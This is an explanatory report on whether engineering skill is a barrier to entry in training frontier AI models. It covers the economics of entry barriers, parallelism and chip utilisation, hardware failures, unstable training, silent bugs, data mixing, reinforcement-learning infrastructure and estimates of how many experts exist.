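# Engineering expertise as a barrier to entry in training frontier AI models

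## What does it mean to say that skill is a barrier to entry?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek somewhat behind. Training one takes a lot of money, a very large number of specialised chips, data from across the internet, and people who know how to do it. It is disputed whether such people are scarce enough to keep out companies and governments that have everything else.

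The claim that skill is a barrier to entry has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, an actor with the money, data and chips still cannot train a frontier model without the expertise. In the weak form it can, but later, at higher cost or with a worse result. A single rich newcomer that reached the frontier with an inexperienced team would disprove the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to disprove, since beginners at any difficult craft are slower and waste more material, and the interesting question is how much slower they are and how much more they waste.

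The two forms are also more alike than they seem, because the frontier moves. If a developer needs an extra year to match today's best model, the result may no longer be a frontier model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a rough idea of the minimum delay. Even a company that knew immediately how to copy a rival's new method would have to start a new training run. If that took three months, the leaders would have three more months to pull ahead. In practice, the company would also need time to find out what works, which would add to the delay.

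### What goes into a training run

A frontier AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting these weights to fit data. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, software measures the error, and an algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The process then repeats with the next batch. Frontier developers do this for billions of weights and up to trillions of examples, so they split the work across a cluster, a large group of chips that exchange partial results throughout the run.

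Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, divide the work into stages. Developers collect and clean the data. In pretraining they put the model through all of it, in the case of text mostly by having it predict what comes next, and get a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good outputs. Sometimes people decide what counts as good, and sometimes a program does, by checking whether a sum is right or a piece of code works. (Some researchers have told The Information, a technology news site, that this order of steps makes little sense, but it is the usual one.)

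Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining as needing a lot of compute and data, and post-training as needing only a moderate amount of compute but a lot of labour. They also report that since the start of 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are in use. This does not necessarily mean that skill is becoming more important relative to chips, because much of the labour is data labelling, which few people would call a rare skill, and artificially generated data is replacing some of it.

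The inputs to training are often grouped into compute, data, algorithms and people. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The word is also used loosely for the chips themselves. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), made on behalf of the European, British and American competition authorities, lists "specialist technical expertise" alongside chips, compute and data as critical ingredients.

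People differ from the other three items on such a list because they work through them. Engineers filter the data, invent or copy the algorithms and keep the chips in use. A developer that lacks skill can therefore appear to outsiders to lack something else, because its chips stand idle or its data is poor. This makes the contribution of skill hard to isolate, and much of the evidence about it is indirect.

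### An early statement of the claim

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) named engineering talent alongside money as a barrier to entry two years before the competition authorities did. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, took as their reference point GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, which cost an estimated several million dollars to train. They wrote that scaling up such models requires skills such as "distributed systems engineering, familiarity with cluster management tools like Kubernetes, low-level GPU programming" and running continuous integration tests. In other words, a developer needs people who can make many computers work on one job, use the software that assigns work to machines, write instructions close to the chip's hardware, and maintain automatic checks on every change to shared code.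 They contrasted this with AlexNet, an image-recognition model that was among the largest of its day about ten years earlier. A graduate student trained it on a desktop machine with two graphics chips, for a few thousand dollars.

All the competencies on the list are skills in large-scale computing rather than machine learning as such, and a cloud company or a supercomputing centre has people with most of them. This is a narrower claim than the one often made later, that only a few researchers have the necessary secret knowledge. The passage also groups money and talent together without estimating how much each contributes to the barrier.

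The paper's own evidence does not separate them either. About a year after GPT-3, AI21 Labs in Israel, Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea and several Western companies announced models of similar size. That fits badly with a strong claim about the frontier of 2021, at least if size is the measure. Universities and volunteer groups did worse. The largest language models that anyone could freely download were between ten and a hundred times smaller than those of industry. Ganguli and colleagues attributed the gap between academia and industry to financial and engineering costs together, and urged academic and government bodies to find ways to hire and keep technical staff. But universities are short of both money and engineers, so their absence from the frontier does not show which shortage mattered.

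### Three kinds of skill

Talk of "talent" merges at least three abilities, and a developer can have one without the others.

The list from Ganguli and colleagues describes running a very large computation reliably. The people who do this have to keep thousands of machines synchronized for weeks and get useful work out of them, but they don't need an opinion on how models learn.

Choosing a training recipe that works at scale is a separate skill. A recipe covers the size and shape of the network, the mix of data and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), a study by the French competition regulator, states that developers can master hyperparameters only through experience, partly because each setting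 changes the effect of the others. Ganguli and colleagues seem to disagree. They stress scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls predictably as compute, data and size grow together, and they think these laws have moved the work away from "artisanal trial-and-error" towards predictable engineering. Both views can be right, because a scaling law allows a developer to calculate what a larger version of a good recipe will achieve, but is less help to someone who does not yet have a good recipe or cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from the recipe or from a fault in the code.

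Of the skills involved, inventing new methods gets the most attention. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models based on the transformer (the network design that most leading models now use), scaling laws, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The essay treats inventing methods and replicating other people's inventions as separate routes for a developer with little compute, and only invention offers a chance to overtake the leaders. An entrant content to arrive close behind the leaders doesn't need inventors if it can find out what the leaders did, but it still needs people to run the cluster.

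Keeping these apart resolves some apparent contradictions. One company that the Autorité consulted thought the ability to stay at the cutting edge of fundamental research was essential. The Autorité also observed that developing language models does not require very large teams, citing the French start-up Mistral AI, which announced its first model a few months after its founding and had just 22 employees in December 2023. These views are compatible because the company was describing what it takes to excel in the field, while Mistral's case concerns how many people it takes to enter it. A small team also does not show that skill is plentiful, since who is on the team may matter even more when there are only 22 people.

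### Why money does not buy it directly

A company can buy the chips it needs, but skills belong to the people who have them, so it can only hire those people. The economist Gary Becker writes in an article for Econlib, an online economics library, that knowledge and skills are called human capital because people cannot be separated from them as they can from their financial and physical assets. He adds that much human capital comes from on-the-job training, which ranges from about an hour for a dishwasher to several years for an engineer in a car plant.

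Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. His example of medical diagnosis is closer to an engineer's work. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. An engineer who glances at the error curve of a training run and senses that something is wrong would be relying on much the same kind of knowledge.

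If the skill is tacit in this sense, published papers will not be enough to transmit it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) 

makes the economic version of this point: even written instructions take tacit knowledge to interpret, and people acquire that knowledge by doing the work alongside someone more experienced. It adds that contracts for passing on such knowledge are always incomplete, which makes the training hard to finance. For an AI developer this cuts both ways. The company that pays for the failed runs from which its engineers learn cannot stop the lesson from leaving with them, and a newcomer can acquire the lesson by hiring them.

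Skills can be more or less tacit, though. Polanyi allowed that studying a skill closely can make some of its elements explicit, even if the learner must still discover how to combine them. A task that only a few engineers can do, by feel, may be documented or automated in software a few years later.

### Two definitions of a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. In 1956, Joe Bain defined it as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without drawing new firms in. In 1968, George Stigler defined it as a cost of production that entrants must bear but firms already in the industry do not. In *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, McAfee and Mialon (2004) say this disagreement has caused considerable confusion in the American courts, which have sometimes used one definition and sometimes the other.

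Bain's and Stigler's definitions can give different answers about scarce staff. This example uses a simple market model from Schmalensee (2004), *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, with made-up numbers. One company sells access to a frontier model. Alone in the market, it earns 25 before the cost of its team. With one rival, the price drops by a third and each company earns about 11. Assembling a capable team costs 15, which a company cannot get back if it gives up, and the cost is the same for a newcomer as it was for the incumbent. The newcomer would spend 15 to earn 11, so it stays away, and the incumbent keeps its high price and a profit of 10. The cost of the team is a barrier by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's, because the incumbent paid it too.

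Now suppose that the incumbent hired early and paid 2, while newcomers must pay 5 for equally good people. This difference in cost is a barrier in Stigler's sense. Two newcomers can still enter at a profit, because three firms in this market earn about 6 each. Their entry cuts the price to half of what the incumbent charged alone. By Bain's definition a barrier remains, but it is much lower than before.

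A company that gives up stops paying salaries, so its unrecoverable costs are mostly recruitment and the compute its team used while learning. Scarce staff can also bargain for a share of the gains, and Schmalensee notes that Bain's definition implies lasting excess profit only where such sharing is unimportant. If a few engineers take most of the gain as pay, their employer may show no unusual profit even though newcomers still cannot enter. Whether AI engineers' skill is a barrier under either definition therefore depends on how many of them there are and how much they are paid.

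Schmalensee also argues that what matters is what an entrant would need to compete effectively, not how good the incumbent is. He therefore warns against reasoning like that of Judge Learned Hand, who in his 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa counted "the elite of personnel" among the company's advantages. Even if OpenAI or Google employs the best engineers in the world, that does not by itself show that a newcomer needs engineers as good.

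A third definition fits the weak claim better than either of the classic ones. McAfee and Mialon define an "antitrust" barrier as a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would, whether or not incumbents once bore it. Because it focuses on delay, this definition also suits governments, which the older definitions leave out. A state that wants its own frontier model may not care what anyone charges for access, but it will care about a two-year delay.

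McAfee and Mialon also distinguish barriers that deter entry on their own from "ancillary" ones, which deter nobody by themselves but reinforce other barriers. Skill could well be ancillary, reinforcing the barrier of high training costs. In the days of AlexNet, a failed run wasted a few thousand dollars, and an untested team could try again. A failed run can now waste many millions, so doubt about a team's ability becomes a reason not to start.

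## Which parts of a large training run need rare skill?

A developer can waste millions of dollars on a training run that never fails outright. The run may go at half the speed the chips allow, or finish on schedule but produce a somewhat worse model than it should have. Preventing this takes several kinds of work, and software now does some of the kinds that specialists did by hand in 2022. Most of the detailed public accounts of training come from Meta, Chinese developers and Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train, so there is the least evidence about the largest runs.

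### Splitting the model across chips

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while each Nvidia H100 chip Meta used has 80 gigabytes of memory. The training algorithm also keeps running records for every weight, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts these at six times the size of the weights. By that figure, the model fills the memory of about 70 chips before it processes any text.

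Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch, and the groups pool their corrections after every step. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication. Those chips have to exchange results inside every layer, so engineers usually keep them in a single server, where the connections are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism puts different parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. These models contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and send each piece of text through only a few.

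According to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), engineers split each layer across eight chips for most of the Llama 3 run, arranged the layers in a 16-stage pipeline, and ran 128 copies of that pipeline. This took 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

Chips in a pipeline usually lose time waiting, because the last chip has nothing to do until the first portion of the batch reaches it, and the first chip has nothing to do at the end. The report gives the ratio of idle time to useful time as (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of chips in the pipeline, M is the number of portions engineers cut the batch into, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip. With 16 chips, 16 portions and one block per chip, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips are idle for almost as long as they work. With four blocks per chip, it drops to 15/64, or about 23%, but the chips have to send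 each other more data.

Meta's engineers even adjusted the model to suit the pipeline. The first stage also has to store the table that turns text into numbers, and the last has to compute the final output, so they gave each of these stages one layer fewer. Llama 3 405B therefore has 126 layers instead of 128. The engineers also wrote one program to estimate how much memory an arrangement would need and another to predict how fast it would run, so they didn't have to try every arrangement on the cluster.

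A newcomer training a standard model no longer has to work out how to divide the job among thousands of chips. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this by combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and the software is public. The paper also warns that these methods scale badly when used naively.

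An unusual model design can bring back the need for rare skill. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). Its experts, the sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens, are spread across many chips, so token data must constantly move between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a program that handles the experts in waves, sending the data for the next wave while the chips calculate the current one. They calculated that this traffic adds no time as long as a chip's speed in FLOP per second is at most 6,144 times the network's speed in bytes per second. When running a finished model, the program was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good alternatives that lacked this overlap. DeepSeek then published the program, so other developers can use it without employing anyone able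 to write it.

### Keeping the chips busy

The combined effect of all this waiting shows up in utilisation, the share of the chips' peak calculating speed that goes into training the model. It enters directly into how long a run takes:

time = FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 405B needed, would take 16,384 H100 chips about 71 days at 40% utilisation and 143 days at 20%, given each chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, a team that reached 40% would pay about $56 million, and a team that reached 20% would pay about $112 million. Near 40%, each percentage point of utilisation is worth about $1.4 million.

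Meta achieved between 38% and 43% of its chips' theoretical peak computing speed. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a system built by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reached 55.2% while training a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 chips. Megatron-LM, the public software from Narayanan and colleagues, reached 41.2% in the same test, so ByteDance's system cut the training time by a quarter.

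Better management of the cluster accounts for only part of this gain. In a smaller test on 256 chips, Jiang and colleagues measured how much each change added to utilisation, which rose by 17.6 percentage points in total. Two changes to the model's design added 5.6 points, and a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, which allows larger batches, added another 3. So about half the gain came from changing what the chips calculated. Someone had to judge that these changes would not make the model worse, and the team checked this on a model with 13 billion weights. ByteDance's engineers also ran both systems in the comparison, and people tend to tune their own system more carefully than the one they are comparing it with.

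Smaller teams report losses of similar size from ordinary causes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Training speed dropped by 22% when the team went from 16 machines to 60, and they had to change how the model was split to recover the lost speed. Correcting a mismatch between number formats in one component made training 13.7% faster, and removing some unnecessary padding from the data gave another 14.5%. Neither fault would have stopped the run, so a team that didn't know what speed to expect might have left both in place.

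One slow machine can hold up thousands of others, because they all have to finish a step before any can start the next. Jiang and colleagues found that some machines consistently took about 10% longer to do the same calculation, and that removing them raised utilisation by 0.7 percentage points.

A harder case was a run that gradually slowed down. The chips' calculation times and the network's speed were steady, so the engineers concluded that the chips must be starting their data exchanges at different moments, and that the gaps were growing. They traced this to a few pieces of code, including Python's automatic clearing of unused memory, which interrupted different chips at different times. No step in this reasoning is unusual, but the engineers needed detailed timings from every chip, which they had built tools to collect, and some idea of what normal timings look like.

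### Surviving broken hardware

Because all the chips work in step, one broken chip can stop the whole run. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state, so that they don't have to start over. When something breaks, they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama 3 run. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. (Wan and colleagues' figure of 2.78 hours includes planned interruptions.) Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The rate per chip is low, roughly one unexpected interruption every six years. But if that rate stays the same and every failure stops the run, a cluster of 100,000 chips will be interrupted about every half hour.

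The failure rate varies a lot between clusters, however. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, that a job on 1,024 chips runs for 7.9 hours on average before it fails. That is about six times as many failures per chip as in the Llama 3 run, and at that rate a job on 100,000 chips would fail every five minutes. New hardware seems to fail especially often. In an April 2025 video about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said that failure rates were high early in the run and dropped significantly later, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video.

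Recovery has to get faster as clusters grow, because failures become more frequent. The system that Jiang and colleagues described took just under ten minutes on average to detect and diagnose a failure, and up to 15 more to catch up with lost work. This is tolerable when failures are three hours apart, but if they were half an hour apart, the cluster could spend most of its time recovering. At $2 per chip-hour, a standstill of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour.

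In 2022 people did much of this work by hand. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, along with the team's day-to-day logbook. The logbook runs to 114 pages, according to a forum post titled *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. The run used only 992 chips. The team's paper, *OPT* (2022), reports that over two months hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and that the team replaced over 100 machines. For each manual restart, engineers paused training and ran tests to find the faulty machine. A page of notes titled *OPT-175B* compares the computation the model needed with how long the run lasted, and estimates that the job was running only 52–59% of the time.

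Two years after OPT-175B, Meta's engineers trained on 16 times as many chips and had to intervene substantially only three times in 54 days. Software handled the other interruptions, and over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Per chip per day, that is well under a hundredth as many manual interventions as OPT-175B needed, though the two reports may count them differently. Automatic recovery had the same effect on a smaller scale with Amazon's chips. *HLAT* (2024) reports 78% uptime in an experimental run without it and 99% in the main run with it. A few spare machines may be enough for a modest cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, with four machines kept in reserve.

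Automation works best when a fault produces an error message. Wan and colleagues classified the incidents in 778,135 training jobs, large and small, that ByteDance ran over three months. When the error message was clear, engineers or software typically noticed the problem within about a minute and found the source in another two to 15 minutes. But about one incident in ten was a hang, in which the job stops making progress without producing an error message. The standard communication software times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. On 16,384 chips at $2 per chip per hour, that wait costs between $16,000 and $33,000.

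The cause may also be the team's own code. Engineers keep changing the software during a run to make it faster or to adjust the training, and deliberate restarts to apply these changes made up 17% of the incidents. Bugs in the engineers' code can also produce the same symptom as faults in the infrastructure. Among ByteDance's large jobs in one month, 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses came from the engineers' code and the rest from the infrastructure.

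ByteDance built a system that can recover from failures without an exact diagnosis. It compares what the processes on all the machines are doing, picks out the group that looks suspicious and replaces the whole group, including any healthy machines. It can also go back to an earlier version of the code to check whether a recent change caused the problem, and it keeps tested spare machines ready. With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. A newcomer with the same software would need far fewer people who can find a broken chip, although the software's developers had to learn from tens of thousands of incidents what to build into it.

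### Unstable training

Training can go wrong even on perfect hardware. The model's measured error, called the loss, should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. It may then recover by itself or keep rising until the model is useless.

The usual fix for a spike in the loss is crude. The loss of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, spiked about 20 times, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that engineers rescued it each time by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches of data. The OPT-175B team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. They also tried a simpler training algorithm mid-run, but switched back when progress stalled. Losing a day's work on 16,384 chips costs about $790,000 at $2 per chip per hour, so it matters whether an engineer can tell a harmless spike from the start of a collapse.

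Large training runs can be stable. Meta saw few loss spikes when training Llama 3 405B and never had to intervene to correct them. The model doesn't use a mixture of experts and its design is close to its predecessor's, so the run may have been stable because Meta made conservative choices.

DeepSeek had a harder time with V4. Going back to a checkpoint helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The engineers noticed that spikes always coincided with extreme values in the layers that contain the experts, and that the router, the component that chooses experts for each token, seemed to make these values worse. They found two remedies. One is to have the router use slightly older weights than the rest of the model. This slows training by about 20%, so their software turns it on only after a spike and turns it off again later. The other is to cap certain values inside the network, for instance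 by keeping them between −10 and 10. *DeepSeek-V4* says that a full theoretical explanation of why these remedies work "remains an open question".

DeepSeek could not have derived either of these remedies from scaling laws. The episode is closer to the French competition authority's view, that developers learn to handle settings through experience, than to the predictable engineering that Ganguli and colleagues described. But DeepSeek has now published both remedies, so the next team to meet these spikes can try them in an afternoon.

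### Bugs that raise no alarm

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a public account of hidden faults in the training of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights. The training ran on 384 chips for about a month. The team had trained several models before and had tested the setup extensively.

Training speed fell sharply within hours of the launch. The storage system had run short of space and was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower storage while the chips still needed them. The team copied the data onto each machine's own disks, but the speed still dipped. They could reproduce the dips on any single machine, which ruled out broken hardware. The dips got smaller when they set a shorter run, so they traced the problem to the program that feeds text to the chips, which was building an index that grew with the number of planned steps. They replaced it with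 an older program, but then the loss looked noisier. The older program was feeding in consecutive passages from the same document, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch, and the team shuffled the data and restarted training.

Two days later the run looked normal, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But after about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than the company's previous model had at the same stage, even though the previous model was little more than half the size. The cause was a mistake in the tensor parallelism. Chips holding different parts of the same layer should have started from different random numbers, but they all started from the same ones. The fix took a few lines of code, and the team restarted the run from scratch.

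Hugging Face found this bug within a day of noticing the gap because the team had tested almost everything else separately, which left few possible causes. The team noticed the gap only because it had measurements from its earlier model. A team on its first run has no such measurements, though it can sometimes get the same information from developers who publish intermediate checkpoints.

The debugging and restart took 46,080 chip-hours. Including more than 100 planned experiments, work outside the main run used 161,280 chip-hours, 58% as many as the main run.

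Larger companies have the same kind of trouble. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers faced several problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms, and they voted on the most likely cause. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the actual cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI developers use. OpenAI's run reached a part of the code that most other users probably never reach. One engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and fixing it cleared up all the symptoms at once. *GPT-4.5*, another page of notes on the video, quotes the staff as saying that the crash occurred only once every hundred or every thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking experiments, adds that such bugs also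 led to wrong results without any error message.

This is odd evidence for the value of experience, because some of the most experienced people in the world guessed wrong. It helped that they refused to live with a rare crash that a less disciplined team might have ignored, and that they had time to keep looking. The staff also said that runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time, so they often misread the signs.

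Hardware can produce silent errors too. A faulty chip may return a wrong number without reporting a fault, and because the chips pool their corrections, the error spreads to every copy of the model. In one such case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. Even on working hardware, repeating a training step can give slightly different results, because computers round off numbers and ordinary training software does not fix the order in which it adds them. To make faults easier to find, DeepSeek's engineers rewrote their core routines to give results that are identical to the last bit, so any difference between two repetitions means something is broken.

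### Choosing settings from small experiments

Testing many settings at full size would take too much compute, so developers test small models and extrapolate. Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion weights, using at most 10^22 FLOP for each. For each compute budget, it found the model size with the lowest loss. It then fitted the curve N = A × C^α, where N is the best number of training tokens, C is the compute, and A and α are constants estimated from the data. Extending the curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested training a model with 402 billion weights on 16.55 trillion tokens.

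This is an extrapolation by a factor of 3,800. An error of 0.05 in α, which Meta put at 0.53, would change the recommended number of tokens by about half. But Meta also found that the loss depends less on the exact balance as budgets grow. Small errors in choosing the size therefore do fairly little harm, and the method has been public for years.

Knowing which improvements carry over from small models to large ones is harder. Hugging Face's rule is that a change that does harm in a small test will also do harm in the full run, but one that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, did some of the testing for its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 on a model with only 3 billion weights.

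Practice at this scale is cheap. Hugging Face's standard test trains a model with a billion weights on eight chips for a day and a half, which costs less than $600 at $2 per chip per hour. A beginner with a modest budget could run hundreds of these tests and learn a good deal.

But small tests cannot reveal a problem that only exists at full scale. Hugging Face's data-feeding program worked well in every short test, then failed in the real run because that run was long. Jiang and colleagues write that many of the hardest stability problems appear only on large clusters. To find such problems before training GPT-4.5, OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs, and it began preparing about a year before the final run. A company with little compute cannot do this, however good its engineers are.

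Established developers can also reuse their earlier findings. For V4, DeepSeek switched to Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting the weights, and scaled its steps so that settings found for the older algorithm would still work. Newcomers can also borrow from published reports. Moonshot, for example, based the design of Kimi K2 on an earlier DeepSeek model.

### Preparing the data

A training run on bad data still finishes, but the model is worse than it could have been. Hugging Face considers data by far the most influential part of training, and thinks the best teams care about it more than about anything else.

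Intuition is a poor guide to choosing the mix of training data. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers can make small models worse because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training material. Earlier research had recommended that a quarter of the training data be computer code, partly because code seemed to improve reasoning in general. When the SmolLM3 team tried this, scores on English tests dropped markedly. They settled on 10%, which did not improve English scores but taught the model to program. They also found the share of text in languages other than English (12%) by trial. In earlier projects, the company had tested automatic methods for choosing the mix, and these did no better than careful manual experiments.

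Developers also adjust the data as they go. During the Llama 3 run, Meta added more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and cut back on material later found to be low quality. DeepSeek filtered out web pages mass-produced by machines from templates, because a model trained on too much machine-made text can deteriorate.

People find some mistakes only by using the model. Hugging Face's staff regularly chatted with unfinished versions of SmolLM3, which is how they discovered a mistake that none of the test scores had shown. Their own software had deleted every system message (the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave in a conversation) from the post-training data.

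All this takes patience and some taste, but the skill is probably not as rare as the skill needed to write DeepSeek's routines. The experiments are cheap, and Hugging Face publishes large datasets it has already filtered. However, the frontier companies keep their data recipes secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much better those are.

### Reinforcement learning at scale

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which a program or another model scores. Developers therefore have to run two large systems side by side, one to generate answers and one to adjust the weights.

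Answers differ greatly in length, which wastes time if the software waits for a whole batch to finish. If most answers take a minute and a few take ten, most of the chips used for generating answers stand idle for nine minutes out of ten. One remedy is to continue training while the slow answers are still being generated, but the model then learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself wrote, which can disrupt training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which generation and training ran independently in the first stage of reinforcement learning and in step in the second.

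Another difficulty comes from using different software to generate text and to train the model. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, but the training algorithm assumes that they agree. *MOLT* (2026), which presents an open framework for this kind of training, cites an analysis that traces sudden collapses in training to this mismatch. DeepSeek removed the mismatch by making its routines give bit-for-bit identical results in pretraining, post-training and everyday use. Few teams could do this. DeepSeek's engineers had to replace Nvidia's standard routine for multiplying matrices and then recover the lost speed in other ways.

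Training AI agents to carry out tasks on a computer requires another system. Each attempt needs its own isolated computer, or sandbox, where the model can run programs without doing damage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek built for this. The paper has more than 80 authors. Probably not all of them worked on the system full-time, but that is a large number for supporting infrastructure.

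This area is younger than pretraining, and the tools are still changing quickly. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several systems from 2026 alone, including one that saves and restores sandboxes within milliseconds and another that moves chips between tasks during a run. A newcomer can use many of these, but has less shared experience to draw on than in pretraining, where the basic procedure has been stable for years.

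### What public tools have made routine

A team that wants to train a standard model on a few hundred chips can now find most of what it needs in public. Hugging Face publishes a free manual on splitting models across chips, the *Ultra-Scale Playbook*. It draws on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The Instella team did all its training, including reinforcement learning, with open-source software on chips made by AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an outside team adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model on 128 Huawei chips, and the training log shows no failed steps. This was a short run on prepared examples, which is much easier than pretraining.

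Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it originally needed. Both estimates are about experienced teams repeating something already done, so they are weak evidence of what a team of beginners could do. Megatron-LM, one of the most widely used public training programs, has about 93,000 lines of code at its core, and Hugging Face describes it as hard for beginners.

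The tools also have faults. The growing index and the repeated random numbers that delayed SmolLM3 were both in Hugging Face's open-source training program, and the bug in the GPT-4.5 run was in PyTorch. Public software saves a team years of work, but the team still needs someone who can read the code and find the cause of a fault.

Public knowledge is weakest where the scale, the hardware or the design is new. The experiments behind the *Ultra-Scale Playbook* used at most 512 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3. The Solar Open team adopted a new generation of Nvidia chips early and had persistent problems because existing software did not yet support them properly. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI needed more chips than it had in any one cluster, so it had to spread the run over several and change the software it had used for GPT-4. Its chief system architect said in the video that keeping the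 run going had been at the edge of what the team could manage, and that another tenfold increase would need a better way to handle failures.

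## How many people have the skill, and what do they cost?

Nobody has counted the people who can train a frontier model. Most estimates come from recruiters and unnamed people in the industry, who don't all define the skill the same way.

York, a Chinese headhunter, thinks about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. His figure appeared in September 2026 in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the competition for AI staff. York gave no method, so the figure is an informed guess. According to the same report, ByteDance's recruiters drew up a list of at most a few hundred names in 2024, when the company began pursuing core researchers. The list is better evidence than York's guess, but it shows whom ByteDance knew about and wanted to hire, and some of them may never have led a training run.

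Estimates that include the United States vary more. In May 2025, eight sources gave Reuters estimates of how many elite researchers can determine whether a model succeeds or fails, ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand. Mealha (2026) writes in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier systems at scale, but also gives no method for the estimate.

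Team sizes are firmer evidence. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of a December 2025 podcast interview, the head of pretraining for Google's Gemini 3 model said that perhaps 150 to 200 people worked on it day to day, including those who handle data, infrastructure and testing. If four other developers had teams of that size, 750 to 1,000 people would have current experience of pretraining at the frontier. "A few hundred" can therefore be right only for the people who lead such work. Recruiters aren't consistent about the number either. Some who try to bring researchers to China tell them that at OpenAI they would be one of several hundred top researchers.

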